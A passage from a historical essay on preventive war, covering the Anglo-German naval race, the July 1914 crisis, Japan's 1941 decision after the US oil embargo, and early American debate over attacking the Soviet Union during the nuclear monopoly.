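| 1908 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 | 64% |

Britain's first-mover advantage was short-lived. For almost three years it had dreadnoughts and Germany had none, but for more than half of that time it had only one. By the end of 1911 Germany had almost reached Tirpitz's goal of two-thirds as many ships as Britain, counting only finished ships.

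Britain had already responded. A German law of 1908 had raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four, and in early 1909 British politicians and newspapers began to suspect that Germany was secretly building even faster. The suspicion had some basis, since notes to the list in Hansard show that the German navy had promised two ships to their builders in autumn 1908, months before the official orders in April 1909. Between June 1909 and January 1910 Britain ordered or laid down eight dreadnoughts, and New Zealand and Australia each added one. British naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1907–08 to more than £44 million in 1911–12, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. The ships also became more expensive, from £1.85 million for HMS Dreadnought to £4 million for a battleship planned in 1912.

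Germany could not keep up with British shipbuilding. The British government raised new taxes to pay for its ships, though doing so caused a constitutional crisis. The German government found it much harder to raise new revenue, and critics in Berlin wanted the money for the army. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British number.

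The two governments never agreed to limit their fleets. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912, but Britain wanted to keep its superiority at a lower cost and Tirpitz blocked any compromise. The race eased anyway, because Germany gave priority to its army from 1912. Early in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, although it left both countries more hostile and influenced Britain's decision to join the war. Defeat in the race also added to German leaders' fear that their country was losing its place as a world power.

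### The fear of a surprise attack on the German fleet

Britain had its best opportunity to destroy the German fleet before 1909, and Fisher talked about using it. In late 1904, soon after he took office, he suggested to the king that the navy should seize the German ships at Kiel. The minister responsible for the navy wrote to the prime minister that Fisher had meant it. Newspapers with links to Fisher recommended a similar attack. Britain had done something similar in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep France from getting it.

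German leaders took the threat seriously. Bülow told the British ambassador that Kaiser Wilhelm II and responsible naval and military authorities had believed an attack was coming. The Kaiser ordered the army and navy staffs to work out how to keep the British out of the Baltic, and they concluded that Germany would have to occupy Danish territory. In February 1905 a junior British minister boasted that the Royal Navy would strike before the enemy had read of the declaration of war in the newspapers. Few people in Britain noticed the speech, but the Kaiser talked of mining the mouth of the Elbe.

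In *Memories*, Fisher described a later conversation, in early 1908, in which he urged the king to "Copenhagen" the German fleet. He claimed that Britain then had seven dreadnoughts fit to fight, but the list in Hansard shows only one. Writing in 1919, Fisher wanted to present the idea as a missed chance to prevent the war. It is doubtful that he was serious at the time. The Admiralty's records contain no study of the attack he proposed in 1904, and he may have talked freely so that rumours would reach Berlin and frighten the Germans into caution.

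The rumours may have deterred Germany. In 1906 the Kaiser gave way to France in a dispute over Morocco, and a senior German diplomat recorded that the Kaiser considered neither the artillery nor the navy ready for war. But fear of a British attack also led Germany to plan an invasion of Denmark and strengthened the argument for a bigger fleet. This is an example of the security dilemma, since British talk that may have been meant to deter looked in Berlin like preparation for an attack.

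Britain could outbuild Germany, so it did not need to strike the German fleet first. Battleships took two or three years to complete, and each side could follow much of the other's work, so the British government had time to order more ships. A raid on Kiel would still have left Germany with shipyards to build another fleet and an army to invade France. The shift in naval power was slow and mostly visible, and Britain could reverse it by spending money. Under those conditions, the theory of preventive war also predicts peace.

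### Russian rearmament and the Schlieffen plan

On land, Germany expected to decline relative to Russia. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1904–05 and then gone through a revolution, and for several years its army was unfit to fight a great power. But it recovered quickly. The government's "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, was to add about 470,000 men, or nearly 40 per cent, to the peacetime army by 1917, along with many more guns. France lent money for railways in western Russia that would carry troops to the frontier faster.

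Russia's railways particularly alarmed the German general staff because of its war plan, named after Alfred von Schlieffen, who was its chief until 1906. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the plan, most of the army would march through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force held the east. The main army would then travel east by rail to fight the Russians. The plan depended on Russia taking weeks to assemble its army, but by 1917 most of the Russian army was expected to be ready about 18 days after mobilisation began, only a few days later than Germany's.

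The staff also believed it had to win quickly. As The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains, Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee argued that the plan helped shape Germany's motive for preventive war against Russia. Russia's manpower and railways were growing gradually, but at some point their growth would make the plan unworkable. A country with a defensive strategy might have seen the same growth as a slow change it could adapt to.

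Dependence on imports was another reason to fear a long war. In *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) showed that a country catching up with the leading power may attack first if it relies increasingly on foreign raw materials and the leader can blockade it. They discussed the Anglo-German rivalry as one example, but their argument only partly fits the outbreak of war, because German leaders hoped in July 1914 that Britain would stay neutral. Bonfatti and O'Rourke acknowledged that Germany could be catching up with Britain while it was ahead of Russia, and the arguments for early war were mainly about Germany's position relative to Russia.

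Germany passed a large army law in 1913, and France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three. The German increase would take effect sooner than the French and Russian ones, so Germany's generals expected their position to be relatively good in 1914 and to get worse each year after that.

### The council of December 1912

In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, was already arguing for an early war. That autumn Serbia and its allies defeated Turkey in the First Balkan War, and Austria-Hungary and Russia came close to fighting over the results. On 8 December, after Haldane had told the German ambassador that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, the Kaiser called his military leaders to the palace. The best-known account of the meeting is *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, a diary entry by Admiral Müller, who headed the Kaiser's naval cabinet.

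The Kaiser said that if Russia supported Serbia against Austria, war would be unavoidable for Germany. Moltke replied, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait eighteen months. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents had more money to spend on arms. Those at the meeting agreed to use the press to prepare the public for a war against Russia.

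Röhl remarked in *Dress rehearsal in December* that few documents from imperial Germany have caused such a stir among historians as Müller's entry on the meeting. The entry is strong evidence of what Moltke wanted, but weak evidence that the meeting reached a decision. Some have taken the meeting as evidence that Germany postponed a war in 1912 and started it on schedule in 1914. The dates seem to match, because the widened Kiel Canal opened in June 1914, eighteen months after the meeting. But Müller complained in the entry that there were "almost no results", and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not present, and the government did not spend the next eighteen months building up the stocks of food and raw materials that a planned war would have required.

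Moltke had not changed his mind by 1914. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that in the spring of that year Moltke had asked him to steer policy towards an early war. Moltke expected Russia to complete its armaments in two or three years, and did not know how Germany would cope after that. Jagow said that he refused.

### The July crisis

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austrian leaders blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, but they needed German support in case Russia intervened. On 5 July the Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador that Austria could rely on Germany even if the result was war with Russia. The Kaiser also said that Russia was not ready for war, and that he would regret it if Austria let such a favourable moment pass. Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the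 assurance of German support, often called the "blank cheque", the next day.

German leaders hoped Russia would stand aside, but they were prepared to fight if it did not. Jagow explained why in a letter to the ambassador in London on 18 July. He wrote that in a few years Russia would have built its railways and its Baltic fleet and would crush Germany by weight of numbers, while Germany's alliance grew weaker. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not run away from a fight if one came.

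Austria took more than three weeks to act. The Hungarian prime minister opposed war at first, many soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and the Austrians wanted to wait until the French president had finished a visit to Russia. On 23 July they sent Serbia an ultimatum that they expected it to reject. Serbia accepted most of the demands, but Austria broke off relations and declared war on 28 July. The Kaiser read the Serbian reply that morning, thought it removed every reason for war, and suggested that Austria stop after occupying Belgrade. Bethmann Hollweg passed the proposal on late and in a weaker form.

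From then on, military timetables left diplomats less and less room to negotiate. Russia needed the longest to assemble its army, so its generals wanted to start early. They also warned the Tsar that a partial mobilisation against Austria would disrupt a full one if Germany joined the war. The Schlieffen plan depended on a period of six weeks, and the German staff saw each day of Russian preparation as using up part of it. In a letter to the chancellor on 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke described how each mobilisation would force the next until Europe's great powers were at war. He expected that war to ruin European civilisation for decades, but he still urged the chancellor to find out quickly whether Russia and France meant to fight, because Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day.

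The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop, received no satisfactory answer, and on 1 August mobilised and declared war on Russia. Other countries could mobilise and then wait behind their frontiers, but Germany's plan required troops to attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. When a misunderstanding led the Kaiser to believe on 1 August that Britain would keep France out of the war, he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible, since in 1913 the staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium the next day, and Britain then declared war on Germany.

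In his count of wars, Reiter classified this one as preemptive, and in the last days Moltke was reacting to Russian mobilisation. But the long-term fear of Russia had already affected the decision of 5 July, when nobody had mobilised and Germany could have advised Austria to hold back. The war plan connected the two motives, because it made German leaders both afraid of how strong Russia would be by 1917 and unable to wait in July 1914.

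### Whether Germany chose a preventive war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, first published in 1961, that German leaders deliberately risked a general war to become a world power. In a later book he traced the decision back to the council of December 1912. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), put more weight on decline, arguing that Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke wanted a war with Russia before it grew too strong, and spent July ensuring that Russia would appear to have started it. Copeland could point to the long delay in forwarding the Kaiser's peace proposal, and to Müller's diary for 1 August, which praises the government for making Germany look like the country under attack.

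In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg told a member of parliament that the war had in a certain sense been a preventive war, because the generals had said that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. His testimony is important because he was chancellor when the war began, but by 1918 he also had a reason to share the blame with the army.

Other evidence fits Copeland's account less well. If German leaders were set on a continental war, it is hard to explain why the Kaiser tried to stop the Austrians at Belgrade, or why Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation on the night of 29 July, after Britain had warned that it might not stay out. Levy argued in a 1990 article on the July crisis that German leaders most wanted a local war in which Austria defeated Serbia while Russia stood aside. They preferred a continental war against Russia and France to a diplomatic retreat,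 but did not want to fight Britain as well. On this reading, they gambled and misjudged first Russia and then Britain. The preventive motive made them willing to gamble, because they thought that if war had to come, 1914 was better than 1917.

Austria's leaders believed that Serbian nationalism threatened to break up their multinational empire, and some had wanted to attack Serbia for years. Levy thought that Austria, too, preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, because it did everything it could to avoid mediation. But Austria would have behaved the same way if its leaders had not expected Russia to intervene. Leaders' actions alone therefore cannot show which outcome they preferred, and the same problem affects much of the argument about Germany.

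Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility more widely. Russia decided to support Serbia and was the first great power to order general mobilisation, and France encouraged Russia to be firm. The alliances turned a quarrel in the Balkans into a test of every great power's credibility. Thomas Otte, in *July Crisis* (reviewed in Military History Matters' *Book of the Month July Crisis*), also held that none of the decision-makers had wanted a European war.

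These accounts differ mainly over what German leaders' fears led them to do. Jagow's letter and Moltke's repeated warnings leave little doubt that the expected shift in power made those leaders more willing to risk war in July, but they are not enough to show that Germany would have rejected a settlement that gave Austria a clear success. Levy's reading fits the evidence better than Copeland's because it accounts for both the reckless assurance of 5 July and the hesitation at the end of the month.

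### Why earlier crises passed

The great powers had survived several crises in the previous decade. Mulligan pointed out in *First World War* that they had not fought each other in Europe for 44 years before 1914, and asked why a general war did not come much earlier if the continent was so militarised.

The first Moroccan crisis, in 1905–06, is especially hard for the preventive-war theory to explain. Russia was losing to Japan and could not have helped France, so Germany would never have a better chance to attack. Some German leaders saw this, but the Kaiser, Bülow and Tirpitz were against war, partly because they feared the British navy. Russia's weakness also made the danger seem distant. A declining state has the strongest military reasons to attack when its rival is weakest, but its leaders may not feel threatened until the rival has begun to recover.

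In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, a province it had administered since 1878 and Serbia wanted. Russia supported Serbia's demand for compensation until March 1909, when Germany insisted that Russia accept the annexation. Russia was still too weak to fight and gave way. Germany and Austria-Hungary concluded that firmness worked, while Russian leaders were determined not to be humiliated again. These reactions made the next crisis over Serbia harder to settle.

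In 1911 Germany again challenged France over Morocco, sending a gunboat to the port of Agadir and demanding compensation for France's growing control. Britain backed France, and Germany settled for some territory in central Africa. No great power's survival was at stake, and neither Austria nor Russia was keen to fight for an ally's colonial claims.

In 1912–13 the quarrel was over the Balkans, and both Austria and Russia kept extra troops under arms for months. Britain and Germany worked together to hold a conference in London, and Germany restrained Austria at several critical moments. Serbia gave up its claim to a port on the Adriatic but still almost doubled its territory in the wars. Many Austrian leaders concluded that conferences did not protect their interests, and in July 1914 they refused another.

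These crises give some support to the claim that danger builds during a rivalry, since Russia was less willing to retreat after 1909 and Austria less willing to negotiate after 1913. But the danger did not rise steadily in every part of the rivalry. Relations between Britain and Germany were better in June 1914 than in 1911, and that improvement may have encouraged Germany to hope for British neutrality.

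The assassination gave Austria a grievance to use as a pretext for war with Serbia, and Germany was ready to provide unconditional support. It also removed an opponent of that war. Franz Ferdinand had opposed fighting Serbia because he thought it would lead to a disastrous war with Russia. The chief of the Austrian general staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, recommended attacking Serbia about 25 times in 1913 alone, and the archduke was one of the people who blocked him.

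Without it, another Balkan crisis would probably have come within a few years, while Moltke and others were still asking for war. The next crisis might have found Germany less willing to back Austria, or Russia more willing to compromise, as in 1912–13. If peace had lasted until about 1917, the Schlieffen plan would have become unworkable, and the generals could no longer have promised a quick victory. German leaders might then have accepted a defensive strategy. But they might instead have attacked in 1915 or 1916, as the deadline approached.

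## Japan, the oil embargo and the attack of 1941

Like the German generals of 1914, Japan's leaders in 1941 expected their country's position to worsen with each year of peace. The United States was building warships several times faster than Japan could, and that summer it stopped selling Japan the oil that the Japanese navy ran on. On 7 December (8 December in Japan), Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, while other forces landed in British Malaya and attacked the Philippines, then an American possession.

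### From the war in China to the oil cut-off

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in July 1937 it went to war with the rest of China. In *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Morton noted that Japanese commanders had neither expected nor wanted a full-scale war there. They could not win it, and it used up resources that Japan had to import. The United States insisted that Japan withdraw completely.

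American economic pressure grew in stages. In January 1940 the United States ended its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, a step that Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”* described as a warning shot. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised expanding the US fleet by about 70 per cent. The same month the government restricted exports of aviation fuel, and it soon banned exports of scrap iron and steel.

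The fuel restriction was deliberately mild. It covered only aviation petrol of 87 octane or higher, so Japan could still buy slightly lower grades (Ahn, 2024, *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo*). By January 1941 Japan was buying ordinary petrol at about five times the 1939 rate. Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, had proposed a complete oil ban, but Sumner Welles of the State Department objected that it might drive Japan to war with Britain.

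In September 1940 Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy. Japan's talks about buying oil from the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) broke down in June 1941. At an imperial conference on 2 July, ministers and military chiefs met before the emperor and decided to advance further south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Later that month Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, which gave them bases within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies.

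President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch took similar steps. An American order of 1 August banned exports of motor and aviation fuel but still allowed other oil products up to pre-war quantities, as the United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported at the time. In practice Japan got no oil, because American officials would not release the frozen money to pay for it. The cut-off was a complete surprise in Tokyo, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of the histories that former Japanese officers prepared for the American occupation authorities.

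### Oil reserves and the naval balance

Japan produced about a fifth of the crude oil it used. The United States supplied between about two-thirds and four-fifths of its oil imports in the late 1930s, depending on the estimate. In July 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for eighteen months of war. American officials had estimated that spring that Japan's stocks would last two years of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran Japan's economic planning board, expected the country to collapse within two years because of the blockade.

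The naval balance was also moving against Japan. In September the US Navy announced that it had contracted for 2,800 vessels since January. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, another of the officers' histories, gives the Japanese navy's forecasts, of which those for the fleet were the most optimistic.

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the US fleet | Aircraft output, Japanese navy | Aircraft output, United States |
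|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1941 | about 75% | | |
| 1942 | | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | about 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | over 100,000 |

The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. Japanese planners thought their yards could build at most 300,000 tons a year, even if the whole economy were devoted to it. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the two fleets combined, Japan's chance would have fallen from 43 per cent in 1941 to 33 per cent in 1943 and 23 per cent in 1944.

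Japan's decline at sea was gradual, and it had lived with American industrial superiority for decades. The embargo made the expected shift much more abrupt, because a fleet cannot fight without fuel. Each month of negotiation also used up part of Japan's oil reserve. The government might otherwise have put off deciding whether to go to war, but now it had to decide while it still had oil.

### What the leaders said

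The imperial conference of 6 September decided to keep negotiating while preparing for war. If diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. Friar Musings' blog post *Momentum to War* (2026) reports that Nagano, when the emperor questioned him, conceded that Japan could not defeat the United States militarily.

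The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to avoid war. Records held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, show that he called the main ministers to his home on 12 October, where the foreign minister said agreement was still possible. Agreement would have meant withdrawing troops from China, and the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, refused. The navy minister would not commit himself. Konoe resigned four days later, and Tojo replaced him with instructions from the emperor to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision.

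The new government's ministers met the military high command almost daily in liaison conferences. On 1 November the new navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, said that the navy had a very good chance in the first battles but could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. He saw great risks in fighting but also in waiting, because Japan would fight at a serious disadvantage if the talks dragged on and then failed. Nagano told a military council on 4 November that Japan had no sure way of forcing the United States and Britain to surrender, and that nobody could say whether it would be winning several years later.

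At the imperial conference of 5 November the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, explained why he wanted to attack in early December. Japan could not keep up with American aircraft production. The Philippines' defences were improving quickly, and the army in Malaya had grown about eightfold since the war in Europe began. By spring the weather would also allow fighting in the north, so Japan might have to face the Soviet Union at the same time. The conference agreed to make two more offers to Washington and to fight if neither succeeded by the end of the month.

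Several former prime ministers still had doubts on 29 November. Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on without either trade or war, and Tojo replied that this would lead to "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December, an imperial conference voted unanimously for war.

Japan's leaders had a preventive motive rather than a preemptive one, because they did not expect an American attack in the next few days. They also did not think that victory was likely. They compared a war they might lose with a peace in which they expected to become too weak to resist any American demand. Fearon attributed this motive to declining states.

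### Why the plan included Pearl Harbor

Japan's main aim was to take an input, the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Taking an input is one of the three aims for which a state may use force in a technological contest. In August, the planners considered four ways to reach the oil. They rejected an immediate attack on the Indies because it would leave strong British and American bases behind the invading force. The navy wanted to take the Philippines first and Malaya last, but by then Malaya's defenses might have become too strong. The army wanted to take Malaya first and the Philippines last, hoping to delay American entry into the war. The navy answered that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could cut the oil route to Japan. The two services compromised on attacking Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

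Once the plan included the Philippines, Japan had to expect the US Pacific Fleet to intervene. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, had been planning a raid on Pearl Harbor since January. Many officers thought the raid too risky because the American ships might be at sea and the Japanese force might be discovered on its long voyage. Yamamoto threatened to resign, and the naval staff accepted his plan in mid-October.

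The planners hoped that the raid and the capture of the Philippines would prevent an American offensive for eighteen months to two years. By then Japan would hold the oilfields behind a ring of fortified islands, and the United States might accept a settlement rather than fight its way through. The plan depended on the United States keeping the war limited, which Japan could not force it to do. Yamamoto warned that capturing Hawaii would not be enough, and that victory would require dictating terms in the White House.

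Morton thought that Japan's main error may have been to attack American territory at all. In a February 1941 Gallup poll, only 39 per cent of Americans were willing to risk war to keep Japan out of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt and his advisers were prepared to ask Congress to declare war if Japan attacked Britain, but Morton's *The Decision for War* argued that a war over European colonies would have divided the country. Japanese leaders knew of the president's intention but underestimated the opposition to it.

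### A model of import dependence and war

Japan attacked the United States first in 1941, although Japan was the rising economic power. Its industrial output grew by 6.7 per cent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 per cent in the United States, which the Depression had hit hard. In the usual account of preventive war, the leading state attacks the rising one. Bonfatti and O'Rourke built their model of import dependence, mentioned in the discussion of 1914, partly to explain why the rising state attacked in this case.

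The model has an industrial leader and a follower that is catching up. The two bargain over a recurring prize, as in the earlier worked example, and the leader makes the offers. Each side needs industry and raw materials to build an army, and the follower has to import some of its materials. If the leader can blockade the follower in wartime, the follower's domestic supply of materials limits the size of its army.

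Let Y be the size of the follower's industry relative to the leader's, and X its home supply of raw materials relative to the total value of what the winner would gain. The follower's chance of winning is then

Y/(1 + Y) without a blockade, and

√(XY) with a blockade that limits its army.

Suppose the follower's industry grows from 50 to 60 per cent of the leader's, so that Y rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Meanwhile, the follower moves workers and capital from mining into manufacturing, and X falls from 0.18 to 0.108. Without a blockade, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 37.5 per cent. With a blockade, it falls from 30 to about 25 per cent. The follower is getting richer but militarily weaker, so it has a declining state's usual motive for preventive attack. War follows if one period's prize is too small to compensate it for the decline.

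Growing dependence would also make a later war harder on civilians, because a blockade would deprive them of more goods. The follower may therefore attack early even if its chance of winning is constant or rising. In an extension of the model, the follower can first conquer a country that produces raw materials. This may remove its reason to attack the leader, but if the follower is also catching up fast, the leader may now attack to stop it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke compared this with Japan's search for self-sufficiency, although the conquest of China was costly and increased Japan's need for Western materials.

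The model shows how trade can make war more likely, but it leaves out two important features of 1941. In the model, the leading power blockades its rival only in wartime, whereas the United States cut off Japan's oil in peacetime. The model also omits the American naval programme, which would have weakened Japan's position even if the oil had kept flowing. Bonfatti and O'Rourke considered wars of this kind too rare for a statistical test, and did not claim that their mechanism alone explained the war.

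### Ideology and army politics

Japan's decision to fight depended on the army's aims as well as the oil figures. In July Nagano concluded from the figures that Japan should avoid war, and he advised the emperor to drop the Tripartite Pact and reach an agreement with the United States. The army would not accept the American terms because they included leaving China after four years of war. Its leaders wanted Japan to dominate Asia, and some officers had long argued that only an empire with its own raw materials could be secure.

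Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, found that Americans underestimated the role of fear and honour in Japanese calculations. Those motives help to explain why Tojo and his supporters preferred probable defeat to submission. Army politics helps to explain why Konoe failed, since he could not keep his government together without Tojo. But the army had held similar ambitions for years without attacking the United States. Ideology explains what Japan refused to give up, while oil and the naval balance better explain why it attacked in December 1941.

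### Whether officials exceeded Roosevelt's orders

Many historians have argued that Roosevelt never meant to stop all oil sales. He told his cabinet on 18 July that doing so could lead Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies and spread war across the Pacific. Irvine Anderson blamed bureaucratic confusion for the complete ban, and Jonathan Utley blamed Dean Acheson, the State Department official who led the committee controlling Japan's frozen funds.

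Ahn re-examined the American records and disagreed. On 24 July Roosevelt told the cabinet that he wanted a noose around Japan's neck but did not want to tighten it yet. He would not exempt oil from the freeze, and he said the policy could change from day to day without a new order. Five days later Acheson told his committee that Welles wanted no action on Japanese applications for the time being. On 31 July Welles reported to Roosevelt that the committee was holding the applications. When the Japanese ambassador complained to Roosevelt on 28 August, the president replied that Japan could still buy oil within its quota, but he did nothing to release the frozen money. In late September the United States formally asked Britain and the Dutch to keep up the ban.

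There is strong evidence that Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, tolerated the ban from late August onwards. The evidence is weaker for the first weeks, when limited sales could still have followed a delay. Officials may have turned a flexible threat into a complete embargo, but Roosevelt and Hull had time to reverse it and chose not to.

### The failed negotiations

Konoe proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt in August. The Americans wanted to settle the main issues first, above all China. Japan's first offer in November would have kept troops in parts of China for about 25 years after a peace treaty, and Hull rejected it. In the second, Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in China.

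American officials drafted a three-month truce in reply. Under it, Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive oil for civilian needs. China protested bitterly, Britain supported the protest, and Roosevelt and Hull dropped the proposal on 26 November. A Japanese fleet left for Hawaii the same day, with orders to turn back if the two governments reached an agreement.

The proposed truce would have ended in late February 1942, and the Japanese navy believed that by March its plan would be extremely hazardous, if not impossible. American commanders wanted a truce partly to gain time to finish reinforcing the Philippines. A truce might therefore have prevented the war by letting Japan's opportunity pass, which also gave Japanese leaders a reason to reject it. Many of them also believed that one concession would lead to further demands. The United States could resume oil sales and stop them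 again later, so it faced a commitment problem like that of a rising state.

Secrecy explains less of the failure, because American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that its second offer was its last. The more serious error was Japan's misjudgement of American resolve, as it expected the United States to prefer a settlement to a long war.

### The embargo as deterrent and provocation

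The embargo seemed to work at first. In a memorandum that summer, U.S. State Department officials judged that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by moving promptly against the Indies. Japan did not attack in August, and it asked for the meeting with Roosevelt. Ahn thought this persuaded American leaders that the pressure was working and would not lead to immediate war. But Japan was preparing its attack during those months, so the lack of a quick response was poor evidence that deterrence had succeeded.

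The threat of an embargo can deter a state only while it still has trade to lose. Once the United States had stopped the oil, Japan had little more to lose by moving further south, and it could regain the trade only by meeting demands that went well beyond Indochina. The embargo also weakened Japan slowly. With eighteen months of oil left, it was still able to fight. Record concluded that deterrence failed on both sides. One of his lessons, quoted in Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, is that economic sanctions can be "tantamount to an act of war".

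Japan had an unusually strong incentive to attack in this case, which is often cited as a warning against chip export controls. It had no adequate substitute for imported oil, and it could seize oilfields from European powers that were losing or had lost a war at home. An embargo gives the target less reason to fight if it can replace the input or cannot capture it. The milder restrictions of 1940 did not lead to war, but they did not stop Japan's advance either, and they encouraged it to stockpile. Continuing to sell oil would also have been risky, because Japan could have used it in a later war against the United States.

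George Luthringer, an American official, proposed a middle course on 30 July. The United States would stop all trade for two weeks, then sell Japan limited amounts of oil in exchange for silk while watching what Japan did. The two weeks passed and the sales never resumed. Limited sales would have slowed the loss of Japan's reserves and given it some trade to protect, but its navy would still have been falling behind and its army would still have been in China.

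## The American nuclear monopoly and the debate over preventive war, 1945–1954

In 1941 Japan attacked a stronger rival because it expected to grow weaker. Four years later the United States was the stronger side and the only country with the atomic bomb. Its leaders soon came to see the Soviet Union as their main adversary, and they knew that it would eventually build a bomb too. Some American officers and politicians called for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb or soon afterwards, but neither President Truman nor President Eisenhower ordered an attack.

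### Bombs, bombers and the date of the Soviet bomb

In the first years of its monopoly, the United States had very few atomic weapons. Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 atomic bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), but in 1946 the United States had cores for fewer than a dozen and lacked teams to assemble them. When Truman learned the true figure in 1947, a witness thought he looked "grim and gray".

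Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* counts the stockpile for each year. Figures for the bombers are less complete. Those in the table come from RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of preventive and preemptive attack; Weapons and Warfare; and a briefing by Montgomery (1950) on the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have carried out an atomic attack.

| Year | US nuclear weapons | Aircraft |
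|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 11 | 30 able to carry atomic bombs (December) |
| 1947 | 32 | |
| 1948 | 110 | |
| 1949 | 235 | more than 120 able to carry atomic bombs (January) |
| 1950 | 369 | about 256 of 512 bombers able to carry them (April) |
| 1951 | 640 | |
| 1952 | 1,005 | |
| 1953 | 1,436 | |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 long-range and 685 medium bombers (March) |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg gave lower numbers for the early years, including 13 bombs in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The B-29 bomber had a combat radius of about 2,000 miles, so even from overseas bases it could reach many Soviet targets only on a one-way flight. Planners had little more than pre-war maps and wartime German intelligence to locate those targets. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dated the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, but tight budgets held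 back the buildup until the Korean War.

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years. Two of the government's senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. In January 1947 the army's chief planner, Albert Wedemeyer, also expected a Soviet bomb within a few years. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged in July 1949 that the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date mid-1950.

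The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft detected the radioactivity a few days later, and Truman announced the test in September. A government planning to attack just before its rival's breakthrough would have needed to know the date, but anyone relying on the CIA's estimate would have expected about four more years to decide.

### What an atomic attack could achieve

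The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union, called Pincher, dates from 1946. Under it, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet industry with atomic bombs while the United States mobilised for an invasion. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) found the same early atomic offensive in the later plans Broiler and Crankshaft, and argued that the planners saw the bomb mainly as a way to win a war rather than deter one.

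Two official studies raised doubts about whether atomic bombing could defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of army, navy and air force officers under General Hubert Harmon reported on the likely effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities. It expected 6 to 8 million casualties and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to weaken its leaders' hold on the country, and it thought the bombing would increase most people's will to fight. It also thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and Asia, although they would later run short of fuel. Holloway noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, built the committee's main finding into their next war plan, Offtackle.

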